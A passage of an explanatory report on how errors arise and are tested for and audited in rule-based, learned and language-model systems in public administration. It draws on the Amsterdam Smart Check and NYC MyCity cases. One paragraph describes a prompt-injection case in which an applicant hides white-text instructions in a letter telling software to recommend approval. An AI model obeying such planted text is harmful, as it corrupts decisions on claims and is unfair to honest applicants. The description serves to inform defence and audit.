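Later studies confirmed that the original model often performed poorly outside Epic's own tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. The results varied far more than chance could explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83. Differences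 between patient populations may account for some of this variation, but so may differences in how research teams defined sepsis, so we can't attribute the whole gap to distribution shift.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems. That is a clear improvement, but results still varied considerably between institutions, and too few alerts were correct. A likely reason for the false alarms is that most hospital patients don't have sepsis, so even a good model will wrongly flag many of them. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

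Doctors would have struggled to discover the original model's weakness on their own. They see one alert at a time, and a single false alarm doesn't show that 88% of alerts are false. They also receive no signal when the model misses a case, just as doctors in Boston received none when the amiodarone alert failed.

### Accidental cues and deliberate manipulation

A model can also succeed in testing for a reason unrelated to the question it is meant to answer. Imagine that a housing authority used to send doubtful claims to a specialist team, which scanned its files in colour while everyone else scanned in black and white. A model trained on images of the files could learn that colour predicts refusal. It would do well on test files from the same archive, because colour predicted refusal there too. Once every office bought a colour scanner, the model would refuse far too many claims.

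A machine-learning model can learn any pattern that helps to predict the recorded outcome, even one that is irrelevant to the decision. A model for housing benefit could learn to use the colour of a scan, which a person writing the rules would never include. An expert might spot this in a glass-box model with a few named inputs, but would have much more trouble finding it in a deep neural network that takes in whole images.

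People can exploit such patterns. In the invented housing score, a parent with an income of €1,300 and rent of €560 had a probability of 0.69, just under the cut-off of 0.70. If she reported her rent as €570, she would pass the cut-off and get the benefit. Under the written rules, rent affected only the amount, so the same lie would gain her €5 a month. She could still cheat the written rules by lying about her income or savings, but those are the facts that decide eligibility under the law, and officials know to check them.

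According to Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, a familiar problem in fraud detection is that people change characteristics that correlate with the outcome but don't cause it, which makes the model less accurate. Agencies therefore have to keep updating the models they use for enforcement. They also have a reason to keep the weights secret, which conflicts with the wish to let outsiders check them.

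Language models can also be manipulated through the text they read, because they take instructions and information in the same form. An applicant could add a line in tiny white type at the bottom of a letter, telling any software to recommend approval. A human reader would not see the line, but the model might follow it. The danger is greater with agents, which can act on what they read.

### Unequal errors between groups

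A model that works well on average may make more mistakes about some groups than others. This is hard to remove because making one error rate equal across groups can leave another unequal. Suppose that 2% of claims to the benefits office from one group are improper and 4% from another, and that in both groups the model catches 80% of improper claims and wrongly flags 10% of proper ones. Honest claimants in both groups then run the same risk of being flagged, but a flag is correct 14% of the time in the first group and 25% of the time in the second.

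If the office made flags equally reliable in both groups, either honest claimants in the two groups would face different risks of being flagged, or the model would catch a different share of improper claims in each group. No adjustment can equalise all three measures as long as the base rates differ and the model makes mistakes. The data cannot determine which inequality matters most, so somebody has to choose.

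### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced this choice when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and its results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first published by MIT Technology Review, tells the story through interviews with the people involved.

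Caseworkers normally decide which applications to send to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser. The city hoped a model could screen applications better, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

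The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up. The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality, age and also postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and set the cut-off at a score of 0.56.

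Employees reviewed a flag before it could lead to a refusal. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists three steps: one employee checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third, from a different department, made the decision. Staff also had training and written instructions to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

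Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the applications it flagged again, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports used the city's figures for the original model to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
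| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to affect each group equally. On that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

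To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the retrained model could learn between non-Western applicants' characteristics and errors. In the city's tests, the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

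Reducing one bias in this model made others worse. The share of flags that were wrong came to differ more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the city had not included in its bias analysis, also grew. Such trade-offs are not inevitable, because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, although Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another.

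In 2023 the city tried the retrained model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

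The model may have flagged too many applicants because caseworkers had already selected its training cases as suspicious, and more than half of those cases had merited investigation. Among ordinary applicants, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. For example, if a model catches 80% of problem cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, 89% of its flags are correct when half of all cases are problems, but only 38% are correct when 7% are problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have dealt with the excess flags by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal may be chance, because dividing the wrong flags from 1,600 applications by sex or nationality leaves fairly small groups.

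It is also unclear how well anyone could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such bias. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but conceded that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination. According to openresearch.amsterdam, however, the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the council's concerns. The investigation by Lighthouse Reports deserves more weight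 because it includes the pilot's results by group. But the city calculated those results itself, for privacy reasons, and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier data.

In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the experiment. The committee wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. This is another instance of the base-rate problem. By the time the city stopped, it had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

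Amsterdam then went back to relying on caseworkers. They have biases too. The city's own test had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the city treated the return to the old process as if it were not a decision. He has a point, although one caseworker's bias doesn't automatically affect every application in the city. Stopping the model removed its bias but left the caseworkers' bias, which nobody had tried to correct as systematically.

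Smart Check is useful evidence because the city took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a readable model, excluded sensitive characteristics, tested for bias, consulted outsiders and kept people in charge of decisions. The model was still not good enough to use, but these precautions allowed the city to find that out after a few months.

### Fluent false statements

Language models can fail by producing false statements that read like true ones. A model calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats. This procedure does not check whether a finished sentence about the law is correct. For example, a model may write "Shops may refuse cash" about a place where shops must accept it, if its training text contains more examples of places where shops have the choice.

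A language model that lacks a relevant fact may still produce a confident-sounding answer, whereas a rule-based system that has no rule for a case will often stop or show an error message. Developers can reduce this problem by having software search a set of official documents and pass the relevant passages to the model. But the search may return the wrong page, or the model may drop a condition when it rewrites the text. The model's software also usually picks among likely words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

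New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to provide trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. When reporters questioned it in March 2024, it answered that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The first two are illegal, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

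Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked, the bot told her she could use it for professional business advice.

The most detailed figures come from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025. The technology office claimed that more than 95% of the bot's answers were accurate, but the auditors objected that it had left some questions out of the total. When they divided by all the questions people had asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. Even these figures relied on the office's own grading, which did not count answers with "room for improvement" as errors.

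In one set of 48 questions that the bot should have been able to answer, it gave no answer to 23, including one about who the mayor was. The auditors also got different results when they repeated a question about business waste. The bot gave a useful answer about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", and its answers could change depending on whether someone typed "NYC" or "nyc". Like the colour of the scanned files, word order and capital letters should not have affected the result here. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities or limited English might get worse answers because of this sensitivity to wording.

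User feedback is a rougher measure. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 of them rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings (71%) were negative. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating, so the true share of bad answers was probably well below 71%. The technology office divided the complaints by all questions, which understates the share because it counts everyone who stayed silent as satisfied, even though a business owner who believes a false answer has no reason to complain.

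The audit does not name the language model behind the bot. Its figures describe the whole service, including the search, the official pages and the limits on what the bot would discuss, so they are not the error rate of any particular model. A newer model in the same service might do better or worse. An agency that wants to know how often its own chatbot will be wrong has to test the complete service on the questions its users ask.

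Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city did not give up language models altogether. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that at least one agency and four mayoral offices had used ChatGPT in 2025, before Mamdani took office, for tasks such as drafting emails and thinking up interview questions. Officials can correct those drafts before sending them, whereas MyCity's answers went straight to the public.

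## How far can each kind's errors be predicted before use?

New York's MyCity chatbot sometimes gave two different answers to the same question. The invented housing rules never do this, and neither does the French inspection score, because its weights stay frozen between versions. Software that always returns the same output for the same input is deterministic. A deterministic program repeats its wrong answers as reliably as its right ones, so determinism is not the same as predictability, though people often treat it as if it were.

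To predict errors, people need either foreseeable outputs or a bounded error rate. An output is foreseeable if someone can work out in advance what the software will do with a case, and therefore whether it will be wrong. An error rate is bounded if someone can set an upper limit on the share of cases the software gets wrong, even without knowing which ones. Similarly, a car insurer can estimate how many of its customers will have an accident next year without being able to name them.

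A rule-based system can be deterministic and still make errors that are hard to foresee. Canada's Phoenix payroll system was supposed to save 70 million dollars a year, but more than half of the country's civil servants had problems with their pay, and the government faced 2.2 billion dollars in unplanned costs (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024, *CUTECat*). *CUTECat* studies programs written in Catala, a programming language for legal texts. These programs are deterministic and contain no loops, so they are unusually easy to analyse, but they can still crash, rest on a mistaken reading of the law, or reproduce a contradiction in it.

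Testers can estimate a range for a learned model's error rate even when they can't predict its individual errors. If a deep neural network gets 30 of 3,000 test claims wrong, its error rate on similar claims is probably between 0.7% and 1.4%, but there may be no way to tell in advance which claims it will get wrong.

### Testing rules case by case

The obvious way to test written rules is to invent some cases, work out the right answers by hand, and compare them with the program's. Public administrations rely heavily on this method, but there can be too many possible cases to check. A program with twenty yes-or-no conditions has $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. A computer can run them all quickly, but someone has to work out the right answer to each. At one minute per answer, this would take one person about ten working years.

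Many faults depend on only a few conditions, so testers don't always need to try every combination. Suppose a fault appears only when the applicant is a student and has a child. A quarter of all combinations contain that pair, so testers who set each condition by tossing a coin would almost certainly find the fault within 40 cases. The table shows how quickly the chance of finding a fault falls as the fault depends on more conditions.

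| Conditions that must all hold for the fault to appear | Chance of finding it with 40 random cases | Chance with 3,000 random cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 4% | 95% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 9% |

Real conditions also include amounts and dates, so testers add cases on either side of each limit, such as incomes of €1,400 and €1,401 for the parent in the housing example.

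Software can also choose the test cases by examining the code. Goutagny and colleagues illustrate their tool, CUTECat, with an invented income tax. The normal rate is 20%, but households earning no more than $10,000 pay 10%, and those with three or more children pay 15%. The tool works as follows:

1. It runs the program on an arbitrary household, say one with an income of $50,000 and no children, and records the conditions that led to the result.
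2. It reverses one of those conditions and uses a mathematical solver to find a household that fits, such as one with the same income and three children.
3. It runs the program on the new household and repeats the process until it has tried every route through the code that it can find.

This process eventually produces a household with three children and an income of $9,000. Both exceptions apply, and the invented law doesn't establish which has priority, so the program stops with an error. A lawyer can then decide what the rule should be before any real family is affected.

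For French housing benefit, the tool generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of processor time. It needs one case for each route through the code rather than one for each possible household. But it only partly supports calculations with dates and lists, so it may miss some routes.

The tool can detect a crash or a contradiction without help, but it can't detect a wrong amount. If a programmer types 12% instead of 10%, the program still runs and returns a tax bill that looks normal, so someone has to compare the result with the law.

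*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) deals with this lack of an answer key in tax software by comparing related cases. For example, if two households differ only in income, the one that earns more shouldn't owe less tax. A stricter test takes two pairs of households that should face the same rate and compares how much the tax rises per extra dollar in each pair. It could find an income range where the program charges 2% instead of 20%, which the simpler test would miss because the tax still rises. Neither test would detect a wrong rate that the program applies to everyone.

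Testers may know that a final figure is wrong without knowing why. *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on turning tax forms into code, points out that simple errors can spread from one line of a long form to the next. Testers therefore need to check the intermediate results as well as the total.

### Proving that code matches its specification

Formal verification can cover every input at once, which makes it more complete than any list of test cases. Programmers write a specification, a mathematically exact statement of what the program must do, and use proof software to check that the code always satisfies it. For example, they could prove that the invented housing program never pays more than €300 a month, whatever income and rent a clerk enters.

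The proof depends on the specification being right. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) examine a two-sentence European rule that limits lorry and bus drivers to nine hours of driving a day but allows up to ten hours twice a week. Their formal version takes a list of one week's daily driving times and returns "true" if none exceeds ten hours and no more than two exceed nine.

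The regulation leaves open which week a driving period belongs to if it starts on Sunday and ends on Monday. Suppose a driver has already driven ten hours on Tuesday and again on Thursday, and then drives ten hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. The last period is illegal if it belongs to the first week, because it is that week's third extension, but legal if it belongs to the second week, where it is the first. A programmer could write a specification for either reading and prove that the code matches it, and could have done the same for Robodebt's unlawful averaging.

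Writing the law in a formal language can still reveal mistakes, because people must settle details that ordinary prose leaves vague. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that work with Catala uncovered a bug in the software France uses to calculate family benefits. The software departed from the legislature's intent on some fine distinctions. *Catala* describes how the language places each paragraph of law beside its code, so that a lawyer and a programmer can compare the two. This makes a wrong interpretation easier to spot, but the lawyer can still misread the paragraph.

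Language models can now write some of this code, which may make formal methods cheaper but adds another possible source of error. *Closing the Loop* cites an experiment on French tax law in which GPT-4.1, an older language model, produced Catala code with valid syntax 88.8% of the time. Valid syntax means only that the computer can read the code, so a program with the wrong income limit could still be counted as valid.

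### Bounding a learned model's error rate

A learned model has no written rule to compare with the law, so developers usually count its wrong answers on cases held out of training. This method can bound the error rate of any system, including one whose logic nobody can read.

A perfect test result doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a model gets a share $p$ of all cases wrong, its chance of making no mistakes in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

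$(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$

If a model makes no errors in 3,000 test cases, its error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a model with an error rate of 0.1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test without a mistake. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

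The bound is weaker for small groups. If only 150 of the 3,000 test cases involve people with a legal guardian, a perfect result shows only that the error rate for that group is probably below 2%, which is twenty times the overall bound.

It also holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the population on which people will use the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that distribution shift can make a model look much better in testing than it is in practice. The recorded answers must also be correct. Finally, developers must not keep adjusting the model until it passes the same test, because the test cases then become a kind of training data.

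*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) shows how much the choice of test cases affects a measured error rate. Singh and Castillo built simple scoring formulas that could replace RisCanvi, a risk score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The formulas predict whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. On the training data, they wrongly predicted reoffending for 26% of the people who did not reoffend. The figure was 43% for people released in 2019, who were not in the training data.

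Part of the reason is that nobody can count as a non-reoffender until five years have passed, so the training data for releases from 2015 to 2018 contained only people who had already reoffended. Testing on a later year was better than testing on a random sample held back from those data, which would have had the same imbalance and might well have hidden the problem.

The rule of three also applies to written rules. Singh and Castillo wrote a rule-based program to label past releases using the legal definition of reoffending. Experts from the Catalan justice department checked random samples of its labels and explained the mistakes, and the researchers revised the rules until the program and the experts agreed. The program then reproduced the official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015, of which there were at least 8,177. This would put its error rate below about 0.04%, though the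 upper limit may be higher if the experts had used some of the same releases to correct the rules. A perfect match also can't reveal a mistake in the definition itself, since both sets of labels follow it.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about one person

Developers could often have trained another model that is just as accurate but gives a particular person a different answer, so you can't predict a model's answer for that person from its low error rate. For example, two models that each get 1% of cases wrong could disagree on anywhere from none of the cases, if they make the same mistakes, to 2% of them, if their mistakes don't overlap.

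The differences can have trivial causes, because training a neural network usually involves some randomness, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the examples. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, warns that relying on any single model leaves some patients with predictions that depend on the random seed, the number used to start generating these random choices. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that one lending model may refuse a loan that an equally accurate one would approve. The refused applicant could fairly ask why the bank chose that model.

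Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, 2026) use such disagreements to decide which cases a person should review. They trained many language models for each of several tasks, including judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The models for each task differed only in their random seeds. For each task, they kept 100 models whose error rates were within three percentage points of the best model's.

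They then gave each case a consistency score, which is the ensemble margin minus the average amount by which the models' probabilities move when someone slightly alters the input. The ensemble margin is the distance between the models' average probability and the cut-off of 0.5. If three models give a claim probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the average is 0.90 and the margin is 0.40. If slight alterations move the probabilities by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.35. Another claim gets 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, so its margin is 0.10 and, if its probabilities move by the same amount, its score is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.25, the software would decide the first claim and send the second to a person.

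In the sentence-comparison task, about 40% of a single model's errors escaped review. The share fell to about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100. Most of the benefit came from the first ten or so models. The larger groups also sent more correct answers to reviewers, which takes up staff time.

This is a useful way to find doubtful cases, but agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. All 100 models learned from the same examples, so they may all repeat any mistake in those examples. The test cases also came from the same population as the training data, and the researchers assumed that human reviewers are always right. The results would probably be worse in a benefits office where neither condition holds.

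How often models disagree varies with the task. Singh and Castillo compared 78 scoring formulas with similar accuracy. Formulas that are each wrong about 35% of the time could in theory agree on as few as 54% of predictions. But two of the 78 picked at random agreed on a randomly chosen person 91% of the time, even though their weights differed considerably. For about 30% of people, the 78 formulas did not all give the same prediction, mostly because those people were close to the cut-off.

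For those people, the researchers suggest using whichever formula gives the lowest estimate of risk, on the principle that doubt should favour the prisoner. This reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43%, the average for the original formulas, to 28%. But it increased the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17% to 31%. The authorities would have to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

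### A thousand errors, clustered or scattered

Suppose an authority decides 100,000 claims with a rule-based system and another 100,000 with a learned model, and each gets 1,000 (1%) wrong. The rule-based system wrongly refuses every parent who shares custody of a child. The people whose claims the model gets wrong have no obvious feature in common, though many have scores close to the cut-off.

A random check of 300 decisions is equally likely to reveal either problem. The chance that all 300 are correct is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the check has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that the reviewers know the right answer. If they have misread the custody law in the same way as the programmer, they will find nothing wrong.

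A single invented test case can expose the faulty rule if the tester thinks of shared custody, but a tester who doesn't could run 10,000 cases without finding the fault. The model's errors are scattered, which makes them harder to target with invented cases, but a large enough random sample of real claims will contain some of them.

The difference is greatest after someone finds an error. With the rule-based system, a programmer can trace the refusal to the custody condition, search the records for everyone else it affected, and correct all 1,000 decisions. With the model, staff can correct the case they found, but that case usually doesn't help them find the other 999. If the check finds three errors in 300 cases, the authority can estimate only that the model's errors affected between about 200 and 2,900 people. To find them, it may have to review every claim. Reviewing claims near the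 cut-off first would help, but it would miss those the model got badly wrong with high confidence.

This contrast does not hold when a model's errors have a common cause. The care-management algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need underestimated the needs of many Black patients in the same way, so once researchers had identified the proxy, they knew which records to examine. If staff discover that a model has learned to reject colour scans, they can search for them all. Singh and Castillo's 78 formulas also made many of the same errors, so replacing one formula with another would often have wronged the same people.

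Errors in rule-based systems can be scattered too. If clerks occasionally forget to record a child, each mistake affects one household, and finding one doesn't reveal the others. Even when a fault in the code is clear, the people it affected may be hard to trace. If the software asked about shared custody but never saved the answer, the authority wouldn't know which applicants it had refused because of the fault.

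## What does it take to audit each kind?

An auditor examining a refused claim wants to know why the system refused it and whether it should have. For example, a parent with one child applies for the invented housing benefit on 10 March. She earns €1,420 a month, pays €560 in rent and has €4,000 in savings. The written rules and the fitted score both lead to a refusal, and she appeals.

### Auditing the written rules

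The auditor first needs the version of the rules running on 10 March. Suppose parliament raised the income limit for parents from €1,400 to €1,500 on 1 March, but a programmer didn't update rule 1 until 20 March. Anyone who read the current code would think the software should have accepted her, and might blame a clerk. Only the old version explains the refusal, so the authority needs to have kept a copy.

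The auditor then checks the recorded income, savings and child against the applicant's documents, and they match. Running the old version on these facts reproduces the steps that led to the refusal. Rule 1 sets her limit at €1,400, and she fails rule 2 because her income exceeds it. Finally, the auditor compares each step with the law in force that day. The legal limit was already €1,500, so the refusal was wrong and the authority owes her €280 a month. It should also reopen the claims it refused before 20 March from other parents with incomes between €1,401 and €1,500.

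The auditor can determine whether the refusal was correct only if the law is clear. If her child spent alternate weeks with each parent, the auditor could find the line of code that ignored the child, but a court might have to decide whether that line applied the law correctly. The auditor also cannot tell from the code whether a payslip is genuine or whether €1,500 is a sensible limit.

### Auditing the fitted score

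In the learned version of the example, there is no written income limit. Say the law grants the benefit to households that "need help with their rent", and officials used to judge this case by case. An audit of the same refusal could go as follows:

1. The auditor retrieves the weights and the cut-off that were in use on 10 March.
2. She checks the recorded income, rent and child against the documents, as before.
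3. She recalculates the score. The sum $z$ is 0.32 and the probability is 0.58, below the cut-off of 0.70, so the authority applied its model correctly.
4. She alters one fact at a time. With €132 less income or €106 more rent, the applicant would have reached the cut-off.
5. She examines the 10,000 old claims used for training. If they include few parents with similar incomes, or date from years when rents were lower, the model had a poor basis for judging this one.
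6. She asks an experienced official to decide the claim again without seeing the score.

The first four steps explain why the claim was refused, but only the last directly checks whether this household needs help. If the official would have granted the claim, the model may still have no fault to repair, because a model makes some errors even when it works as designed.

If the model were a deep neural network, the auditor could still rerun it, but she would learn very little from the arithmetic between the facts and the score. She would depend much more on changing the inputs and comparing the results. She could find that a change in rent reverses the decision, but she wouldn't learn why, or what the model would do with a combination she hasn't tried.

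Auditors also test for discrimination by submitting two claims that differ only in, for example, nationality. The housing score would pass this test because nationality is not among its inputs. The test is more useful for a language model that reads applicants' letters, since the model might respond to a name. But passing doesn't rule out unequal treatment. If people from one group often rent rooms informally and can document only part of their rent, the score will underestimate their need. To detect this, the auditor has to compare error rates between groups across many real applicants.

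### Was it the same rule for everyone?

The applicant may also wonder whether the authority really used its official rule in her case, or whether someone singled her out. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, call the property she is asking about procedural regularity: an authority decides every case under an announced set of rules, applied consistently. They want computer systems to be able to prove four things:

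- The authority used the same rule for each decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controlled any random choices involved.

Publishing the source code doesn't prove any of this, because the authority might have run something else. Code is also hard to check by reading. The Heartbleed security flaw remained for two years in software that anyone could inspect. With a learned model, the code may contain only the training method, while the decision rule is in the weights. Some agencies also need to keep their rules secret to prevent cheating.

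Kroll and colleagues therefore propose cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Before taking any claims, the authority uses a mathematical function to turn its rules into a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rules from it. If an applicant later sues, the authority gives the court the rules and a key, and the court checks that they match the published code. Changing even one income limit would break the match. An ordinary log gives weaker protection because someone can rewrite it. An authority could still publish a fake code that no rules and key will ever match, so there has to be a penalty for failing to produce a match.

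Procedural regularity would not have prevented Robodebt, whose averaging rule was harmful even when officials applied it consistently. Kroll and colleagues accept that a consistent procedure can still be bad policy. In a reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools can't guarantee an absence of bias, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. For example, a hospital using the care-management algorithm that treated cost as a proxy for need could have proved that it applied the same formula to every patient and still have under-served Black patients.

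### What evidence does each system leave?

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares the evidence that different systems leave behind. Solozobov, an independent researcher, lists six kinds of evidence an investigator needs and checks which ones each system produces without extra tools. The learned model he considers is frozen and has a human reviewer, and the agents are groups of language models that delegate tasks to one another.

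| Evidence | Rules | Learned model | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What information the system had | Automatic | Needs extra tools | Needs extra tools |
| The logic it applied | Automatic | Automatic | Hidden |
| Where the line between outcomes lay | Automatic | Needs extra tools | Unrecoverable |
| Signs of how reliable the decision was | Automatic | Needs extra tools | Hidden |
| When and why a person intervened | Automatic | Needs extra tools | Unrecoverable |
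| Time records that nobody can secretly alter | Needs extra tools | Needs extra tools | Needs extra tools |

Rules score five out of six (0.83), learned models one out of six (0.17) and agents zero. These scores are one author's judgments, which he has not tested on working systems. When he instead gives half a point for evidence that needs extra tools, rules score 0.92 and learned models 0.58, so better record-keeping would close much of the gap. Agents still score only 0.17. Their logs may list every action without recording why anyone authorised it, and a second run may go differently.

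The paper's most useful contribution is its distinction between replaying a decision and judging it. The housing authority can replay the applicant's score and get 0.58 each time without learning whether a score was a suitable way to assess her need. A record also preserves the information the system received, whether or not it was true. If an employer had reported the wrong income, replaying a complete record would reproduce the wrong refusal.

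Even replaying a decision takes preparation. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a government system should be able to produce the same output from the same inputs when someone challenges a decision. This requires keeping old versions of the system and their parameters, and documenting the training data. For a language model that picks words with some randomness, the agency would also need to save the random choices or the settings that generate them. An agency that rents its model may be unable to rerun a version once the supplier withdraws it.

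### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should avoid much of this trouble by not using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. In her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she mainly argues against building a second, simpler model to explain the first. If the simpler model always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. If it agrees 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

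The usual objection to requiring readable models is that it means accepting more errors. A complex model can pick up patterns that a short formula misses, and a patient whose cancer goes undetected gains little from a readable explanation of the mistake.

Rudin replies that the trade-off is often a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age, income and previous convictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. On data from Florida, three rules learned by an algorithm predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. The rules predict rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She adds that developers who can read a model are more likely to notice and fix errors in the data,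 which can make the final system more accurate.

Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for benefits and credit, though not guaranteed, and it is less persuasive for photographs or free text, where the raw inputs have little meaning on their own. For those, she suggests building readability into the model, for instance by having it compare parts of an image with typical examples. Finding a good readable model can take more computing and more expert work than training a black box, so a supplier may not bother unless its customer insists. To address this, Rudin proposes that a company selling a black box for high-stakes use should have to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

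A readable model can still be biased, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. But if Rudin is right about accuracy, an authority that chooses a black box for benefit claims makes its system much harder to audit and may gain nothing in return, so it should at least have to show that it tried a readable model.

### Explanations that come afterwards

Many organisations already have black boxes and use software to explain individual outputs. One popular method, SHAP, divides the gap between a person's score and the average score among the facts the model used. For the housing formula, the part due to income is easy to calculate:

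$-0.4 \times (\text{her income} - \text{average income})$

If the average applicant earns €1,100, income lowers the parent's $z$ by 1.28. If the authority compares her only with other parents, who earn €1,500 on average, income raises it by 0.32. Both calculations are correct, but she would read the first as "your income counted against you" and the second as "your income helped". A further problem with a black box is that the software usually has to estimate these contributions.

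Other tools produce a short rule for each output, such as "refused because income is above €1,400 and there is no child". In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) tested Anchor, a well-known example, and report that two of its rules can apply to the same case but give different outcomes.

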